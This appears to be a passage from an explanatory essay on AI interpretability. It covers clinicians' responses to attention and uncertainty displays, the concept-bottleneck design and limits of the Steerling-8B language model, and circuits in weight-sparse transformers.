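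Medical experts rated attention-based explanations less favourably. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked five experts to each sort 200 research articles by type of study, with help from a language model that highlighted words according to its attention weights. The experts' average ratings for the highlights were at most about 3 out of 5, while the model's predicted probability scored above 4. For systematic reviews, the highlights scored 2.58 when shown as background colour and 1.75 when shown as bars under the words. Both displays used the same kind of attention weights, so the ratings depend partly on how the weights are displayed. Carvallo and colleagues did not report whether the highlights made the experts more accurate.

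### Showing people the uncertainty

The experts' preference for a probability suggests that Bayesian methods might help doctors even without giving reasons for their predictions. A good uncertainty estimate could also show a doctor when to look more closely, like the warning about the unusual apartment. In most experiments so far, uncertainty estimates have changed people's trust in the model more reliably than they have improved people's decisions.

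*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study by Zhang and colleagues in which people appropriately accepted an AI system's advice more often when it displayed high confidence. Their decisions did not improve, however, because they struggled with the same cases as the system. Referring doubtful eye scans to a doctor could also fail if the doctor finds the same scans difficult.

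The way uncertainty is displayed also affects how people respond to it. In a large experiment with language models, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual tokens (words or parts of words) made people agree with the model more without helping them find its errors. A single uncertainty rating for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers. Showing uncertainty for particular relations within the answer led people to do fewer web searches and click fewer links, perhaps because they treated the display as a substitute for checking.

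Explaining an AI system's uncertainty may have little effect on people's confidence in their decisions or their reliance on the system. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) tested about 200 people, comparing explanations of the system's uncertainty, explanations of its verdict and no explanation. Participants' average confidence in their own decisions was 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7 respectively, and they reported relying on the system to a similar extent in all three conditions. They were more confident when the system's stated certainty was high (about 5.9) than when it was low (about 5.6).

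*Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026) tested Monte Carlo dropout as a source of warnings for AI agents rather than people. The spread of a chest X-ray model's predictions helped to reveal its errors. An agent that supported clinical decisions benefited from a yes-or-no flag but not from the raw numbers. Doctors may respond differently, though the two experts who tried RetainVis also wanted fewer numbers and clearer pointers.

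There is less evidence from clinicians, and the studies are small. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, five medical experts saw pictures of blood cells with a model's prediction and an uncertainty score. They agreed with the model in 12 of the 30 responses where it was wrong. The researchers take this to show that scores alone do not prevent overreliance. But some of the wrong predictions had low uncertainty scores, which encouraged the experts to agree. Nobody judged the same pictures without a score, so the experts might have agreed even more often without it.

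In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians made 270 assessments of a model's outlines of diseased areas on spinal scans, with and without its uncertainty. Seeing the uncertainty raised their trust from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 (0.8 standard deviations) and cut the average review from 45 seconds to 39. They also rated the outlines higher, at 3.7 instead of 3.4. These measures don't show whether the physicians caught more mistakes, and faster reviews by more trusting doctors could mean they caught fewer. Trust rose from 2.8 to 3.7 among the residents, who are still in training and may be the least able to tell when an outline is wrong.

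## Large language models built to be interpretable

Most of the models described so far answer one narrow question, such as whether a patient will develop heart failure. A large language model generates every word of its answer and can write about almost anything, so no short list of inputs like RETAIN's 615 codes could cover its subjects. Nearly all language models are transformers, which already compute attention weights, but those weights don't explain a model's output as exactly as RETAIN's contributions explain a risk score. Making a language model interpretable to that degree therefore requires a special design.

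### Why attention maps don't add up

A transformer's attention weights can't show exactly how much each input token contributed to a prediction, because the model repeats its attention step in many layers. In each layer, every token takes in a weighted mix of other tokens' vectors, and a small nonlinear network then transforms the result. RETAIN applies each weight to the embedding of a single visit, but from the second layer onwards a transformer applies its weights to vectors that already combine information from several tokens.

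Suppose the first layer turns the second word of a sentence into an equal mix of itself and the first word. The second layer then gives the second word a weight of 0.9 and the first a weight of 0.1. Its attention map gives most of the weight to the second word, yet the first word supplies 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55 percent, of the sum. A model with 32 layers and 32 sets of weights in each layer produces 1,024 such maps. Multiplying them together would trace the mixing but not give an exact split, because the nonlinear networks between the layers do not process each word's share separately.

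The last step of a transformer is much simpler. The model ends up with a list of numbers h for the position it has to fill, and the score of each possible token y is

score(y) = h · W_y

where W_y is that token's list of output weights. RETAIN's last step has the same form, apart from the bias. If designers can make h a sum of parts that people understand, the score splits exactly among those parts, however complicated the earlier layers are.

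According to the survey by Gao and colleagues, Backpack language models store several fixed "sense vectors" for each word, which capture its different meanings. A transformer reads the text and computes a weight for each vector, and the weighted sum determines the output. This is RETAIN's design applied to text, with simple embeddings and complicated weights. It has the same limitation, since a word can also affect the output by changing the weights on other words.

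Concept-bottleneck language models make predictions from named concepts. One of them, CB-LLM, has a second pathway for information the concepts miss, and its training is meant to remove information about the concepts from that pathway. Another design, codebook features, builds each hidden state from a few entries in a learned list. It needs no labelled concepts, but people have to work out what the entries mean, and researchers have tested it only on fairly small models.

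### A vocabulary of 33,000 concepts

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies the concept approach on a much larger scale in Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model built by the company Guide Labs. Guide Labs has a commercial interest in showing that interpretable models perform well, because its product Clarity runs on Steerling.

Training a concept bottleneck requires text labelled with concepts. No suitable collection existed, so Madsen and colleagues made one. They cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks, and a language model gave each chunk free-form tags. For a passage on finding rare Pokémon, the tags included "gaming" and "random-generation". A program then sorted the 14 million different tags into 80,000 clusters. The researchers discarded the incoherent clusters, had a language model name the rest and merged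 near-duplicates. Adding some labels for tone and similar attributes brought the total to 33,732 concepts. Finally, they trained a classifier to recognise the concepts and ran it on 1.5 trillion tokens of text.

The labels became less accurate at each step. A language model rated how relevant they were to their chunks from 1 to 5. The original tags averaged 3.62, the concepts derived from them 3.50, and the classifier's labels 2.94. Madsen and colleagues count a rating of 2 as a success because it means the concept is at least minimally present. Steerling learned from the classifier's labels, so many of its examples of a concept probably mention it only in passing.

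A small study tested whether people recognise the concepts. Nine people saw lists of words that were unusually common in the chunks with a given label, and gave 303 responses covering 100 concepts. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55 percent of responses and were incoherent in 17 percent. In a second stage, eight people rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where each name came from. The language model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and 2.72 or less for names borrowed from related concepts.

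The names therefore seem at least as good as names people would choose, though the study covered only 34 of the 33,000 concepts. It tested the labels on the training text, not the concepts inside Steerling, so a name can fit its word list even if the trained model uses that concept for something else.

### How the concept layer splits a score

Steerling is a diffusion language model. It trains on text in which a random share of the tokens has been replaced with a blank marker, and learns to predict the missing tokens. To generate text, it fills in a block of 64 blanks, starting with those it can predict most confidently, then moves on to the next block.

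The concept layer sits between the transformer and the output weights. A small network reads h and gives each named concept i an activation aᵢ between 0 and 1. Each concept also has a learned list of numbers Kᵢ, much like a word's embedding. The layer computes

named part = Σ aᵢKᵢ

In the same way, it computes an unnamed part from about 101,000 further concepts that have no labels. Whatever is left of h is the remainder:

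remainder = h − named part − unnamed part

The layer adds the three parts and multiplies the sum by the output weights. Each named concept therefore contributes aᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) to the score of token y. Here is an invented example for the word "valve".

| Part | Activation | Effect on the score at full activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Surgery | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
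| Plumbing | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| All unnamed concepts | – | – | 1.5 |
| Remainder | – | – | 0.6 |
| Score | | | 4.8 |

The final version of Steerling uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at each position, so a reader never has to look through all 33,732.

Several training penalties shape these parts. One compares the activations with the concept labels. A label covers a whole chunk, so the model only has to detect the concept somewhere in it. If the activation at position t is aₜ, the model's probability that the chunk contains the concept is

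1 − Π(1 − aₜ)

An activation of 0.2 at each of ten positions gives 89 percent. Training can therefore reward weak activation throughout a chunk without a clear peak, which makes it harder to tell which words the concept refers to. Another penalty trains the unnamed part to reproduce what the labelled concepts leave out, and a third penalizes overlap between its information and theirs.

### What the exact split leaves open

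The three parts would add up to the right score even if the named concepts were meaningless, because the remainder makes up any difference. If the activation for heart disease in the example were 0 instead of 0.9, the remainder would rise from 0.6 to 2.4 and the score would still be 4.8. Editing a concept changes the output only if the remainder stays the same. Anyone could split an ordinary transformer's score just as exactly by choosing some directions and calling the rest a remainder. The value of Steerling's split therefore depends on whether training made the concepts meaningful and the remainder small.

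Madsen and colleagues encourage a small remainder by randomly dropping 10 percent of it early in training and 30 percent later. They also tried removing the remainder completely, but the model lost too much capability, so they kept it.

Madsen and colleagues measure the result by "concept contribution", the combined size of the named and unnamed parts as a share of all three parts. It was 0.876 before instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests, and 0.893 afterwards. In the example it is (2.7 + 1.5) / 4.8, or 0.875, although the named concepts supply only 56 percent of the score. It would still be 0.875 if the named concepts supplied 0.3 and the unnamed ones 3.9. Madsen and colleagues give no separate figure for the named concepts, so it is unclear how much of Steerling's output those concepts explain.

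The measure also doesn't account for parts that cancel out. If the named part is 3, the unnamed part −2 and the remainder 0.5, concept contribution is 0.91, yet the remainder makes up a third of the final score of 1.5. Instruction training nearly doubled the measured overlap between the named and unnamed parts, from 1.55 to 2.86. When both parts carry the same information, the split between them is partly arbitrary.

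*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter condition, requiring that a model's concepts determine its output. If a model calls something an apple because it is small and round, changing the background of the picture should make no difference. Steerling fails this test if only named concepts count, because the unnamed part or the remainder can change the output while the named concepts stay the same. Barbiero and colleagues argue that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability results from poor design, and report that their own language models match equivalent opaque ones. Steerling's developers found that they needed the remainder, so there was a trade-off in their design at least.

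### Whether the concepts mean what their names say

Steerling's concept loss, which measures how well it detects the labelled concepts, is 0.002. This low value doesn't by itself show that detection is good, because the loss is an average over all 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. The classifier gave each chunk about eight labels in its own test. If that is typical, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also have a loss of about 0.002.

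The tokens that each concept promotes provide better evidence. A language model rated how well each concept's name matched the tokens whose scores the concept raises most, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5. This suggests that most named concepts have roughly the right effect on the output, but it does not show whether they activate at the right times.

Steering is a more direct test. The researchers add a concept's list of numbers to the model's hidden states while it generates text, then check whether the text is about that concept. A language model rated each text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and on its quality. After the main training run, roughly a third of the concepts never activated, no matter how strongly the researchers added them.

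| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after the main training run | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Even after further training, steering was no better overall than simply asking the earlier version of the model. The improvement in steering is also weaker evidence about the concepts than it seems, because the further training included steering, with concepts added to the hidden states and the model trained to respond with related words. A good response afterwards shows that this training worked, but the concept could still play a different role when nobody is steering.

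The split also starts late in the calculation, so it shows that "heart disease" raised the score of "valve", but not how the transformer's layers came to activate "heart disease". RETAIN has a similar gap, but its contributions can be traced back to codes in the record. To connect Steerling's output to the words of a prompt, Madsen and colleagues use integrated gradients, a post-hoc method. It moves each word's embedding gradually from the blank marker to its real value and adds up the effect on the score. The blank marker is a better starting point than a list of zeros because Steerling has learned what a blank means. The points in between are mixtures of a blank and a word, which the model was not trained on, although Madsen and colleagues describe the whole path as familiar to it.

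A third kind of explanation retrieves passages from the training data that resemble the output. Madsen and colleagues state that this resemblance does not show that the passages caused the output.

They also argue that a fixed list of concepts helps with the Rashomon effect, because every model trained this way explains its output in the same terms. That makes two models easier to compare, but one could still attribute a word to "surgery" and the other attribute the same word to "heart disease".

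### What the concept layer costs

Madsen and colleagues measured how much the concept layer reduces performance by training diffusion language models and ordinary ones, which write from left to right, with and without it. The model sizes and training lengths covered three orders of magnitude of computing power. They conclude that the reduction is small and stays fixed as scale increases.

The offset they describe is in the exponents of the fitted curves, which set how fast the loss falls as computing power grows. The curves imply that a thousandfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by 34 percent for the ordinary design without concepts and 38 percent with them. For the diffusion design, the figures are 31 and 39 percent. The models with concepts improved faster, which is good evidence that the penalty did not grow in the range tested.

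But this is partly because the smallest models with concepts were unusually bad. The list of concepts is the same size in every model, so the concept layer makes up about 89 percent of a model with a 10-million-parameter transformer but only 4 percent of Steerling. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes the improvement look steeper than it would be at larger sizes. Steerling's own loss was 2.72, worse than the 2.61 that their best curve predicted. The experiments therefore do not show how much the concept layer reduces accuracy at 8 billion parameters. To measure that, someone would need to train Steerling again on the same data without the layer.

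Madsen and colleagues instead compare Steerling with models from other groups that used 2 to 16 times more computing power. The table gives average benchmark scores in percent, with a different set of tests for each column.

| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
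| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, Steerling scores about 10 percent below the other models' average of 57.8, as Madsen and colleagues report, and 23 percent below the best of them. After instruction training, the version that people would talk to scores 26 percent below the average. The other models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the gap to current models is larger.

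Not all of this gap is due to interpretability. Some of it comes from the difference in computing power and from training mistakes unrelated to concepts. Late in the main training run, the researchers hid too many tokens at once, and the model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell by about a quarter from its peak. The training data also contained little mathematics or code. A further 150 billion tokens of training raised the knowledge score by 17 percentage points and the score on school mathematics by 30. Steerling shows that a model with a concept layer can roughly match ordinary models from 2023, far surpassing earlier designs of this kind, but it does not show that interpretability comes with almost no loss of performance.

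### Removing most of the connections

Steerling leaves the transformer itself opaque. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI try to make it readable as well in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each unit connects to just a few others.

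Researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for a circuit, meaning the smallest set of units that could still do the task when every other unit was frozen at its average value. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall accuracy. Deleting only the circuit badly damaged performance, which showed that the model depended on it.

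The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention step uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. The model then writes the matching closing mark. Unlike RETAIN's contributions, the circuit also shows how the model sets its attention.

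Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and writes two brackets if the average is high enough. Long lists dilute this average, so they should cause mistakes. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, which is less than a single bracket among 10. When the researchers made a nested list very long, the full model wrongly closed it with one bracket. Ordinary transformers of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting new mistakes is much stronger evidence of an explanation's faithfulness than merely looking sensible.

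However, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues studied only three circuits by hand. They chose circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. Even in a sparse model, the parts of a circuit have other uses. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could have traced the circuit without knowing the task. Freezing units at their average is also a fairly lenient test. The circuits do not fully pass a stricter test, which replaces the supposedly irrelevant values with values that the model produces on real text.

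*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not the case in ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run, which is a far larger increase than Steerling's. One reason is that graphics chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes it easier to interpret but less capable. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights is both more capable and easier to interpret, but the researchers have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the most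 capable models.

Researchers hope to use sparse models to study ordinary ones. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' hidden states. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. A second experiment, on when to write a colon, had a weaker effect. If this works more widely, the interpretable model would become a tool for explaining a black box, and its explanations would need the same checks as those from any other post-hoc method.

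### Whether ordinary networks are already readable

Both approaches assume that people can't read an ordinary transformer directly. The usual reason is that a single unit, or neuron, seems to respond to several unrelated kinds of text. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, from 2023, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers have therefore looked for meaning in combinations of neurons, or tried to change the neurons themselves. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a LessWrong post from 2022, describes an early attempt to change them by replacing the function each neuron applies to its input. This gave more of the neurons a recognisable meaning, with little or no loss in performance.

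Ordinary neurons may be less confusing than such examples suggest. A neuron's positive and negative activations could have separate, clear meanings. For example, a neuron might be positive for legal language and negative for recipes, which would seem confusing only to someone who examined both together. A neuron like the one in the 2023 example could also serve different functions in different texts, but only one at a time.

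If most neurons in ordinary models turned out to be readable, there would be less reason to use sparse training, which takes 100 times more computing power to produce readable units. The distinction between ante-hoc and post-hoc explanation would also blur, since these neurons would be interpretable without anyone having designed them to be.

An ordinary language model would still be hard to interpret even if each of its neurons had a clear meaning. A model of Steerling's size can have more than 400,000 neurons, which affect one another across dozens of layers. To learn why it chose a particular word, someone would still have to find the few neurons that mattered and switch them off to check. Steerling, by comparison, presents at most 32 named concepts for each token.
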